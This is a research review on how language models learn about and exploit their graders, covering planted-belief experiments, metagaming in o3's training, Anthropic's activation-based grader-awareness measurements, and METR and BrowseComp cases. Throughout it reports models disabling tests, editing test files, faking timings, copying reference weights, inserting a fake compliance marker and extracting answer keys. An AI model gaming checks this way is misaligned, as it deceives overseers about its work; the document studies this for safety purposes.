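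Unlike documents that describe a grader, these examples directly make a model more likely to write the exploit, whether or not it understands why the exploit passes. Qwen2.5-7B almost always used the trick it had seen, disabling the check. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that found an exploit unaided, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B may have learned little more than a particular piece of code, which reinforcement learning could have made common without the model learning anything more about the grader.

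Khalifa and colleagues found that the models also exploited tests more often on a different coding benchmark, by returning hard-coded answers, so some broader tendency seems to have transferred. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3 to 38 per cent, but the increase was measured after reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

### Exploiting biases that training did not reward

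To show that a model uses information about its grader, researchers need behaviour that neither examples nor rewards have taught it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports such behaviour. The researchers wanted to test whether teams of auditors could discover a model's concealed goal, so they trained a model on documents describing invented preferences of reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes regardless of the dish, or disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on most of these preferences, but left five out of this second stage. The model exploited those five as well.

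Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The preferred answer exploited more biases than the other, and they removed any pair where one of the five reserved biases was relevant. Training still made the model exploit the reserved biases more.

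Simple selection does not easily explain this result. Rewarding a model for adding chocolate to recipes should not make it stop recommending doctors unless something connects the two behaviours. Here the documents connected them by describing both as ways to get a high score from a reward model. If a model in ordinary training knew several weaknesses of its grader, rewarding it for exploiting one might similarly lead it to exploit the others.

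However, when Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the reserved biases less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect their filter missed some answers that could have exploited a reserved bias but did not, and that imitating those answers taught the model not to exploit these biases.

They also gave models news articles that mentioned a new preference, attributed either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. The original model, a version of Claude Haiku, became 11 percentage points more inclined over training to favour preferences attributed to reward models over those attributed to others. The Llama version changed only slightly. Its behaviour may have depended more on the particular list it had learned than on a general aim of pleasing reward models.

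The researchers supplied the list of biases, so neither model discovered them for itself. The researchers then trained the model to use the list, with answers written under instructions to maximise the reward model's score.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and another party, such as users, prefer. The preferences concern harmless choices of coding style, not exploits. One such choice is whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.

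Each account of the grader's or the users' preference consists of about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe only that preference and not how an AI system responds to it, because the model could otherwise imitate the AI in them, as may have happened with the stories about Claude.

An early version with only one party failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Setting two parties against each other blocks this kind of inference.

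In this example, the grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader rewards them, minus the rate in the copy whose grader rewards loops. The table gives invented rates for three kinds of model.

| Model's behaviour | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
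| Mostly follows users | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
| Follows neither | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Suppose the original model used comprehensions 60 per cent of the time. The first model's rate then rises or falls with the grader's supposed preference. If a model wrote more comprehensions only because both sets of documents kept mentioning them, the rate would be higher in both copies and the gap between them would stay at zero.

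Differences in percentage points become misleading near 0 or 100 per cent, where there is little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore mainly report the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates in the two copies. The first model in the table has a gap of 2.23 on this scale. If its rates were 99 and 90 per cent instead, the gap would be only 9 points but 2.40 in log-odds.

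### The gap during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and its checkpoints also wrote about graders in their reasoning. The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair on three style choices, in both directions.

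Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards between the early and late checkpoints against all three other parties. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some longer ones.

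A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

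| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A similar change appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

At the late checkpoint, the 87 per cent rate of promise-breaking was close to the rate before any document training. Telling the model that its grader rewarded finishing tasks therefore changed little, and far less than telling it that the grader rewarded honesty. The model may already have been acting as if its grader rewarded only finished tasks, which would be a reasonable belief after long training on tests. But at the early checkpoint both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length, so comparisons with the original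 rate are hard to interpret.

These results all come from one training run. They show that o3 became more responsive to beliefs about its grader, but not when o3 would have formed accurate beliefs on its own. The gap is plotted against training progress rather than the exploit rate, so the results don't show whether it grows before exploitation does, or how long before.

### Testing the measure on models with known behaviour

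To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned that way, and the finetuning may have been too weak to reverse it. Changes in the gap are therefore easier to trust than its absolute size.

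The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to exploit their graders by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to exploit its grader. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

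The documents about coding style didn't mention editing test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than one trick. But the comparison has only before and after measurements, so it can't show whether learning about graders led the models to exploit them or repeated success with exploits made the models more responsive to whatever a grader rewards.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may not be using the planted belief. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results, and models that could recall a planted belief when asked sometimes failed to use it in complex tasks. Jose and Stastny planted the belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour in a Llama model, which consistently expressed that belief even when challenged. But after learning to exploit,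 it became more misaligned than a model without the planted belief. Stating a similar idea in the prompt during training did prevent the misalignment. A planted belief may therefore affect later learning differently from one the model acquired in the usual way.

### From planted beliefs to ordinary training

The OLMo results show that reading descriptions of exploits can be enough for a model to learn to use them habitually during reinforcement learning, and the Llama results show that documents can speed this up. For GPT-OSS 120B, planted descriptions were neither sufficient nor necessary. In Golechha and colleagues' runs, it read about three tricks that would have worked but did not learn to exploit. On Yudelson and Ivanov's more varied tasks, it found many exploits unaided, including replacing the program that ran its test commands with one that always reported success.

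Planting beliefs also can't show whether a model in ordinary training learns about its grader before exploiting it, because the researchers give the model a description of the exploit at step 0. To find that out, they would have to leave the model uninformed, save checkpoints before its first exploit, and test each one for knowledge of the actual grader.

The contrastive method could provide part of that test. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap might give early warning of exploitation. But the gap does not measure what the model knows about its tests, so the method would have to be used alongside a measure of that knowledge.

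## Reasoning about graders in the training of frontier models

The companies that train frontier models are well placed to see what a model learns about its graders without being told. They run reinforcement learning against many graders, save checkpoints and can read everything the model writes during training. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published some of their findings. In both companies' runs, models reasoned about graders more often as training went on, but neither company has shown that exploitation followed.

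### Metagaming

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's capability-focused reinforcement learning that took place before any safety training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to describe a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario its task describes. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do inside it. A model is metagaming if it reasons about which hidden tests will run on its code, or if it follows an instruction only because a monitor might notice a violation. Reasoning about scoring does not count if the prompt already gives all the available information about it.

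A model's reasoning about its grader can be wrong. For example, a model might correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Metagaming is a kind of reasoning about the grader, and it counts as knowledge of the grader only when the model's guesses are accurate.

Many of o3's guesses were detailed. In a scenario that pushes it to falsify a log, o3 speculated that a language model might judge how believable its answer was, and that the training environment might look for certain keywords. In an impossible software task, it considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted, and whether they would catch how it had got around the requirements.

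### What changed during o3's training

The best-known figure from this work is the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test, which is narrower than metagaming as a whole. That share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although OpenAI had not trained the model on tasks of that kind. The model never wrote this on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test, including on OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering tasks. The rise on engineering tasks matters more for the question of how models learn their graders, because those tasks are closer to what the model was training on.

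The model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this as a hint that training changed how readily the model thought about being tested but barely changed its ability to recognise a test. That would fit the prior-knowledge account, in which reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses what it learned in pretraining. But recognising a test is easier than knowing what it fails to check, and they did not measure whether the model knew that.

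In the log scenario, the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a grader, but that alone is unlikely to explain the rise in this scenario.

As training went on, the model also searched its working environment for a grader more often. A monitor can detect these searches in the model's commands even if its reasoning does not mention them. They show that the model expected a grader, but not that it had learned what a particular grader would accept.

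Some words changed meaning during the run. At first, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario that was observing or scoring it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these uses only through extensive manual reading. In the five scenarios they examined most closely, the model also wrote "Redwood", apparently a reference to Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

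This drift makes it hard to measure grader reasoning over time with a list of words. A list made at the start of the run would miss much of the later reasoning, while one made at the end could exaggerate the rise by over-representing expressions that the late checkpoints happened to use. A language model that reads each passage in context should do better, but it still has to recognise that a "scoreboard" might be a grader.

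### Grader reasoning with very few successful exploits

Over the same period, the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments, even though by the end o3 was metagaming in 62.1 per cent of its attempts at the impossible coding task. An engineer who treated metagaming as a warning of reward hacking would not have seen widespread hacking follow, at least during the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied.

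Exploits could still have occurred early on at a very low rate, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not report when the first one occurred, so their results cannot show that grader reasoning came before it. They also measured metagaming on evaluations but exploitation on training tasks. Calculating how far grader reasoning preceded exploitation would require measuring both on the same tasks and knowing when exploitation began.

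o3 may have been at an early stage, when it reasoned about graders but did not yet exploit them. Some of Beigi and colleagues' checkpoints had high knowledge scores shortly before exploitation rose sharply. If o3 was in the same position, exploitation should have risen soon afterwards. To test this, OpenAI would have to follow the run further, or compare several runs with the same exploit rate but different amounts of metagaming.

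Another possibility is that metagaming is a habit that training can reinforce even when it doesn't lead to exploitation. A model that reasons about what the hidden tests contain while writing a sorting function might check negative numbers, duplicates and an empty input. Its code then passes more often, and training reinforces the reasoning along with the code. If the grader is sound, such a habit could spread throughout a run without ever producing an exploit. Beigi and colleagues saw something similar when they switched their model to the intended reward. The model could still explain its exploits but almost stopped using them.

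Behaviour in the test scenarios is also consistent with a habit. In one, o3 privately fills in a survey about future upgrades, then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers, and it can falsify the copy. Over the training run, o3 considered a growing variety of things that might earn reward, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. A model that was learning how its grader works should narrow its guesses, but o3 had never trained on this scenario, so it had no scores to correct them with.

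The detectors may also have missed exploits. The published rate counts only successful hacks that OpenAI observed, so even many failed attempts would not have raised it. Wu and Tang's small models began with failed attempts. An exploit good enough to get past hidden tests might also get past a company's detectors. However, o3 wrote so freely about graders, penalties and ways around its instructions that people reading its reasoning would probably have noticed large-scale exploitation.

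Of these explanations, habit needs the fewest assumptions for the period studied. The same may not hold later, because a model that habitually considers what a grader checks is well placed to exploit a weak grader.

### After safety training

The released version of o3 had also gone through safety training, and the effects varied widely between scenarios. In the impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a scenario that gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

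The fall in the log scenario may be a success, or the model may have kept reasoning about what the scenario rewarded without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which happened. They are also wary of training a model directly against written metagaming, because that could simply teach it to avoid detection.

OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool and 0.03 per cent of turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These low rates in ordinary use suggest that something about training and test environments prompts this reasoning, although the samples came from different models and the rates count only what the models wrote.

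### Written guesses during the training of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders both in what its models write and in their activations, and it publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, describes cases of such reasoning from relatively early in reinforcement learning. Most involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, on tasks whose prompts did not clearly indicate that anyone would grade the work.

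In one case, the model was adding a post to a business's social media scheduler and considered whether to include a signature. It reread the instructions, listed four things that "the grader probably checks" and noted that the instructions did not require a signature. In another, the user asked for a lesson to go live automatically on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be running behind the model's, instead of asking what the user wanted.

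Anthropic considers these cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, put appearing to succeed above succeeding. That seems fair for the lesson with the impossible date, but less so for a third example, in which the model picked the more readable of two equally correct ways to write a query with the grader in mind. Anthropic found no clear instances of the final model openly reasoning about a grader in this way, and the final model also made fewer misleading claims about success than its predecessors.

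A more telling example comes from a review of 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. In one transcript, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards faced a biology task with two competing requirements. It favoured one, reasoning that a mistake there would certainly lose marks, while the grader probably could not verify the other. This was only one transcript, and Anthropic classed it as an ordinary weighing of trade-offs, but it is much closer to knowledge of a gap in the grading than a general remark about being graded.

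### How activations become text

If models can reason about graders without writing it down, counting the cases in their text will underestimate how often they do it. Anthropic therefore uses a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder turns an input into a compact code, then tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. The closer the rebuilt version is to the input, the more of the input the code has captured. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a short passage of text that people can read.

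To search a training run, Anthropic first records activations from a middle layer of the network at chosen tokens as the model works through a task. Each recording is a long list of numbers, which a component called the activation verbaliser turns into a short description in words. A Claude model then classifies each description by whether it refers to a grader or marking scheme. Episodes that pass this stage go through another classification step, which separates cases where the model in training was only aware of being graded from cases where it was adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

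The verbaliser describes a model's activations in words, so it can reveal reasoning that researchers did not think to look for, whereas a linear probe can find only the concept it was built to find. In the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task in which the model was required not to use macros but used them anyway. It also put an unused variable called `No_macro_used`, set to true, at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about being checked, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations at that point included "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

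The verbaliser's descriptions can include false details even when they capture most of an activation. They can also pick up a topic from the surrounding text. In a conversation about retraining a model against its will, for instance, the descriptions mentioned sabotage, and Anthropic warned that the subject of the conversation might have prompted this. Even a correct description shows only that the model associated its situation with a concept, not that it reasoned about the concept or acted on it.

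Anthropic's other tools do not always agree with the verbaliser. When Anthropic measured a related property, whether models suspect they are being tested, the verbaliser's descriptions correlated only weakly with the linear probes across transcripts. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, did not find grader awareness at all. Anthropic suspects that the problem lies in its feature sets or in how it interpreted them, but the failure could also reasonably be taken as evidence against the verbaliser.

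### Unwritten awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic applied the verbaliser to tens of thousands of episodes from throughout Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, reading fifty randomly chosen tokens from the model's own text in each. In about 5 per cent of episodes, it found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned. It judged grader awareness exploitative in 0.5 per cent of all sampled episodes, including those whose prompts discussed grading, so the two figures do not imply that a tenth of the unmentioned cases were exploitative.

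Reading fifty tokens per episode gives false alarms many chances. Suppose that one flagged description is enough to flag an episode, and that the tool wrongly flags a share $f$ of descriptions, independently of one another. The share of episodes with at least one false alarm is then

$$1-(1-f)^{50}$$

If $f$ is one in a thousand, this comes to 4.9 per cent, about the same as the rate Anthropic found. A tool that was right 99.9 per cent of the time could therefore produce the whole result through errors alone.

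The Mythos Preview card gives a rough idea of how often such tools raise an alarm in ordinary work. Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions for unwritten suspicion of being tested and flagged seven, or 0.26 per cent. If each token had that error rate, checking fifty tokens per episode would flag about 12 per cent of episodes. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's check was for a different concept at a different position in the text, and some of the seven alarms may have been genuine.

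The sampling also misses cases. If a model thinks about its grader at one token in a hundred, a random sample of fifty tokens will include one of them only about 40 per cent of the time. In another Mythos Preview case, the descriptions mentioned a grader at about a tenth of tokens while the model deleted a test file, which a sample of fifty would almost certainly have caught. Anthropic thinks its 5 per cent estimate may be too low and says it does not trust the method to give precise rates. Early experiments gave it some confidence that the awareness is not just an artefact of the verbaliser.

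### Riskier training environments for Claude Fable 5

Comparing groups of episodes is more informative than measuring a single rate, because errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. Anthropic made such comparisons in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It divided its coding environments into those at high and low risk of "grader hacking", its term for exploiting graders that are language models.

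Anthropic reports that awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and that exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the card, gives rates of 24 per cent for awareness and 6 per cent for exploitative awareness in high-risk environments, compared with 3 per cent and 0.5 per cent in the others.

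A constant false-alarm rate cannot explain a difference of that size. For false alarms alone to produce 24 per cent in one group and 3 per cent in the other, the tool would have to err nine times as often per token in the high-risk group. It might err somewhat more there, because those environments reward aspects of behaviour that a language model judges, such as how the assistant presents its work. Their transcripts may therefore contain more prose that a verbaliser or classifier could mistake for concern about a grader.

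Anthropic checked the result with linear probes. It took the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared them with activations from longer versions, which added, for example, that a language model would grade the code on its style. The difference between the two gives a direction $v$. For each sampled activation $h$, the score is the cosine similarity

$$s = \frac{(h-\bar h)^{\top}v}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

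where $\bar h$ is the average of all the collected activations. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those, higher in the transcripts that the verbaliser had flagged. This is real support, but both methods read the same tokens, and a direction built partly from sentences about style could respond to talk about style.

Awareness also increased over training. At successive snapshots, Anthropic measured passive and exploitative awareness separately with the verbaliser, and used a monitor to detect references to nonexistent instructions in the written reasoning. All three measures rose in the high-risk environments, and passive awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. The increases occurred mainly in those environments, so they probably don't just reflect the verbaliser working better on later snapshots.

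The published trends do not establish Mowshowitz's conclusion that the model learned not to put this awareness into words. If training had taught the model to hide its reasoning, the written form should have become rarer while the unwritten form persisted. In these environments both became more common, and the written form was far rarer throughout. Opus 4.8 fits the conclusion better because its open speculation about graders faded by the end of training, but it could equally have stopped speculating altogether.

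Anthropic sorted environments by how exploitable they seemed from their prompts and objectives, but did not report how often the model exploited each one. The results therefore cannot show whether awareness predicts a later rise in exploitation, or whether it improves on predictions based on the current exploit rate alone. They also come from a version of the model that differs from the released one in ways that Anthropic calls important.

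### Suppressing grader awareness

To test whether the awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic computed three directions in the same way and weakened them at every layer while the model worked on a random sample of the high-risk tasks. It kept the change small enough that output quality hardly suffered. For comparison, it used a direction from two irrelevant sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station.

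Anthropic counted three presentation habits that it believed the graders encouraged. The model tended to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, and announce that it was following the user's instructions. All three became less common when grader awareness was suppressed, and the reward for behaviour also fell. The substance of the model's solutions changed little, although Anthropic did not quantify other effects.

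This is the best evidence from a frontier run that a model acts on some representation of its grader. It nearly passes the test that removing a signal should reduce exploitation while honest performance holds up. However, the behavior that fell was a set of verbal habits that please a judge. These habits count as exploitation only if they raise the score of work that fails the task, which Anthropic did not measure.

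The directions may also represent more than awareness of a grader. Weakening the most specific of the three reduced reward the most. That direction was apparently built from a sentence about "using a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge", so weakening it could reduce stylistic flourishes directly. A comparison with directions built from sentences about trains cannot rule this out. A better comparison would be a direction built from a sentence about writing in an ingratiating style that does not mention a grader.

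A further experiment shows that awareness of graders is one cause of the habits, but something else in the training prompts also contributes. In real coding sessions inside Anthropic, the model showed little awareness of graders. The company then edited training prompts to resemble those sessions more closely, with more natural requests and parts of the software that real users have. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness declined only modestly.

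Neither company has tried replacing a grader during a frontier run to see whether the model's reasoning changes to match. OpenAI came closest, by altering the scenario that gives o3 a reason to do badly. In the usual version, the prompt says that scoring above a threshold will block the model's deployment. In the altered version, scoring below the same threshold will block it. Reasoning about the evaluation grew over training only in the usual version, so it is sensitive to what a score will lead to. This doesn't show whether the reasoning would also track a change in what the grader checks. Anthropic could examine that by replacing a style judge with a test suite, describing the change in the prompt, and reading the model's activations before any further training.

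### Classifiers, chosen environments and self-reporting

Most of these measurements depend on language models at several stages. In Anthropic's pipeline, a Claude model produces the activations and other Claude models judge the descriptions. The company has not published error rates for the grader-awareness judgments, measured against human labels. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review of the earlier card, objects that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. The objection has some force here, since a classifier that often refers to graders in its own reasoning may also find them in ambiguous text. Asking people, or a model from another company, to label a few hundred descriptions without knowing which environment they came from would do much to answer it.

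The rates also depend on which environments were chosen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they had no principled reason to combine the five scenarios they examined most closely, which they first chose for technical convenience. Those scenarios test for misconduct, and few training tasks resemble them. Anthropic's 24 per cent applies to coding environments that the company had already identified as risky. An average over all of the company's training would be lower, as the 5 per cent for Opus 4.8 suggests, though that figure comes from a different model and excludes awareness that the prompt had suggested.

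Outsiders cannot repeat either study because they have neither the checkpoints nor the training tasks. Apollo's part in the o3 work provides some independence, but the account still rests on OpenAI's data, and a phrase like "very low" does not let readers judge how many exploits there were. Companies have reasons to play down problems in their own models, but both companies could have kept quiet about grader awareness, and Anthropic published its first results while openly doubting their precision. Anthropic uses probes to monitor its training runs but says it never used the probe scores as a direct training signal. That gives its measurements an advantage over those of a company that trains its models to score well on such checks.

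Anthropic's reassurance about Fable 5 should be treated with more caution than its measurements. The company sees no reason to think that grader awareness is significantly harming the model's alignment, partly because a general tendency to exploit should have shown up in its alignment tests. But the model often suspects that it is being tested in those evaluations. Mowshowitz worries that rewarding a model for what looks good to a grader teaches it to aim for that in general, even when awareness of the grader doesn't change a particular answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence either way, and says it would help to strengthen the grader-awareness directions instead of weakening them and see whether the model exploits its tasks more often.

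## Cases of a model examining its grader within a single task

Later checkpoints of o3 searched their environments for a grader more often, but averages over a training run don't show what a model does with what it finds. A few transcripts of single tasks show a model working out how its answer will be scored and then scoring well without doing the task.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes an excerpt from an OpenAI training run, taken from work by Baker and colleagues. The model's program keeps running out of time, so the model starts looking for the "simplest hack". It then reasons that the tests "only call main and check return", and plans a program that reports success immediately when its input is empty. The model writes down what the tests miss after it has decided to look for an exploit but before it settles on one.

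### METR's tests of o3

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, described many cases of models examining their grader within a single task in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR was testing the models rather than training them, so exploitation here means getting a high benchmark score without doing the task.

Several cases come from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. One task is to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reports that the model sometimes altered the timing functions so that the calculation appeared to take almost no time. Another task is to write a faster version of a script that finetunes a model. The new script must produce nearly the same weights as a reference model, and o3 could copy the reference and skip the training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*,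 a one-week replication by a software engineer, gives METR's reward hacking rate for this task as almost 100 per cent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports METR's later figure for GPT-5, which also covers HCAST, a broader set of tasks.

| Model and tasks | Exploits METR found |
|---|---|
| o3, all attempts | About 1% |
| o3, speeding up a calculation (RE-Bench) | 5 of 24 runs (21%) |
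| o3, speeding up a finetuning script (RE-Bench) | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5, RE-Bench and HCAST together | 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) |

The visibility of the scoring might explain the high rates. In the finetuning task, the model can read in the prompt how its score depends on running time and how far its weights may differ from the reference. A reworded prompt in the replication also includes the name of the scoring script.

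But this task differs from an ordinary coding problem in other ways. The model can access the reference weights, a faster script always scores better, and the model can check its score before submitting. Any of these could encourage exploitation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that METR's rates are specific to its tasks and set-up and do not isolate a cause. It recommends that such reports state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code. To measure the effect of visibility, METR would have to run the same task with the scoring code shown and with it hidden, changing nothing else.

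Models also try to exploit graders they cannot see. Rogero quotes a later METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the grader in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It tried various ways to extract the grading material from the testing software. Because the model and tasks were different, the figure is little evidence of how visibility affected o3, but it does show that hiding the grader does not guarantee a low rate of attempted exploits.

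Cases with hidden scoring are also more useful for finding out whether a model learns about its grader, because when the prompt explains the scoring, the model only has to notice the gap between the scoring and the intended task.

### Instructions and warnings

METR also tried different instructions. The model exploited the task in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. Two other wordings gave 70 per cent, including one that said the work would help Alzheimer's research. All these rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit about 20 runs per prompt. If so, the difference between 80 and 95 per cent is only three runs, which is too few to show that asking for intended methods increased exploitation.

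METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* concludes that the models knew this behaviour went against what users wanted and did it anyway. The replication suggests that a warning about disqualification might change this behaviour. In its version of the finetuning task, o3 exploited the scoring in all ten runs with the original prompt. Telling it that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference. When the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 did so in only three of ten runs. If the warning had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about once in 650 tries.

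The failed instruction described what the user wanted, while the warning described what would happen to o3's score. This difference fits Højmark and colleagues' account of reward-seeking, in which a model responds to beliefs about what its grader rewards. It could also be that o3 just took a threat more seriously than an instruction. In the same experiments, o3 described the grader, writing that "the scoreboard calculates log(seconds)", and identified a gap in it, writing that "Real training is unnecessary for scoring".

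In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, though this line did not mention cheating. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The study covered one task and took a few days, but the size of the change suggests that Fable 5.2 was adjusting to what it thought someone was measuring.

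Warnings can also change which exploit a model looks for. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the testing infrastructure.

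### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

The clearest published case comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in early 2026, with one copy of the model directing others. On two of the questions, the model worked out which benchmark they came from and obtained the protected answer key.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how this happened. The model started with ordinary research, which in one case used about 30 million tokens and covered dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to suspect that the question came from a test because it was so oddly specific. It went through the benchmarks it knew, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp. In one of the two cases, it confirmed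 the answer from the key with a normal web search before submitting it, while in the other it submitted the answer directly.

The model tried to do the task honestly, ran out of ideas, investigated the grader and only then exploited it. Wu and Tang saw a similar order across training, where models turned to exploits when honest work earned too little reward, but here it happened within one task and without any change to the model's weights. Before the task, Opus 4.6 could name several benchmarks that contain questions like this one, but it learned during the task which benchmark it was in and how to get the answers.

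Anthropic had not restricted how the model searched, and does not classify the behaviour as an alignment failure. That is reasonable as a judgment of whether the model followed its instructions. The second case is still an exploit as defined here, because BrowseComp is meant to measure whether a model can find answers by browsing, and the model took this answer from the answer key.

In 16 other tasks the model tried the same approach and failed for technical reasons. In four cases the model searched for the benchmark instead of an answer, and never gave a usable answer. Investigating the grader can therefore lower a model's score, in which case training would discourage it.

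The effect on the benchmark score was small. The Decoder gives rates of 0.87 per cent for the multi-agent set-up and 0.24 per cent for a single agent, which match the 11 and 3 "unintended solutions" in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. These solutions include more than the two answer-key cases. Most of the others probably involved answers that had leaked onto the web, since Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model still got eight right, so the multi-agent score fell by three questions, from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

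### Mistaken beliefs about the grader

The 16 failures on BrowseComp came from technical obstacles. In other cases, the model's idea of how the grader works is wrong. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 recordings of AI agents working on benchmark tasks and found 419 episodes of exploitation across 314 of them. For each episode, the researchers recorded the steps in causal order and the first visible condition that the agent later used.

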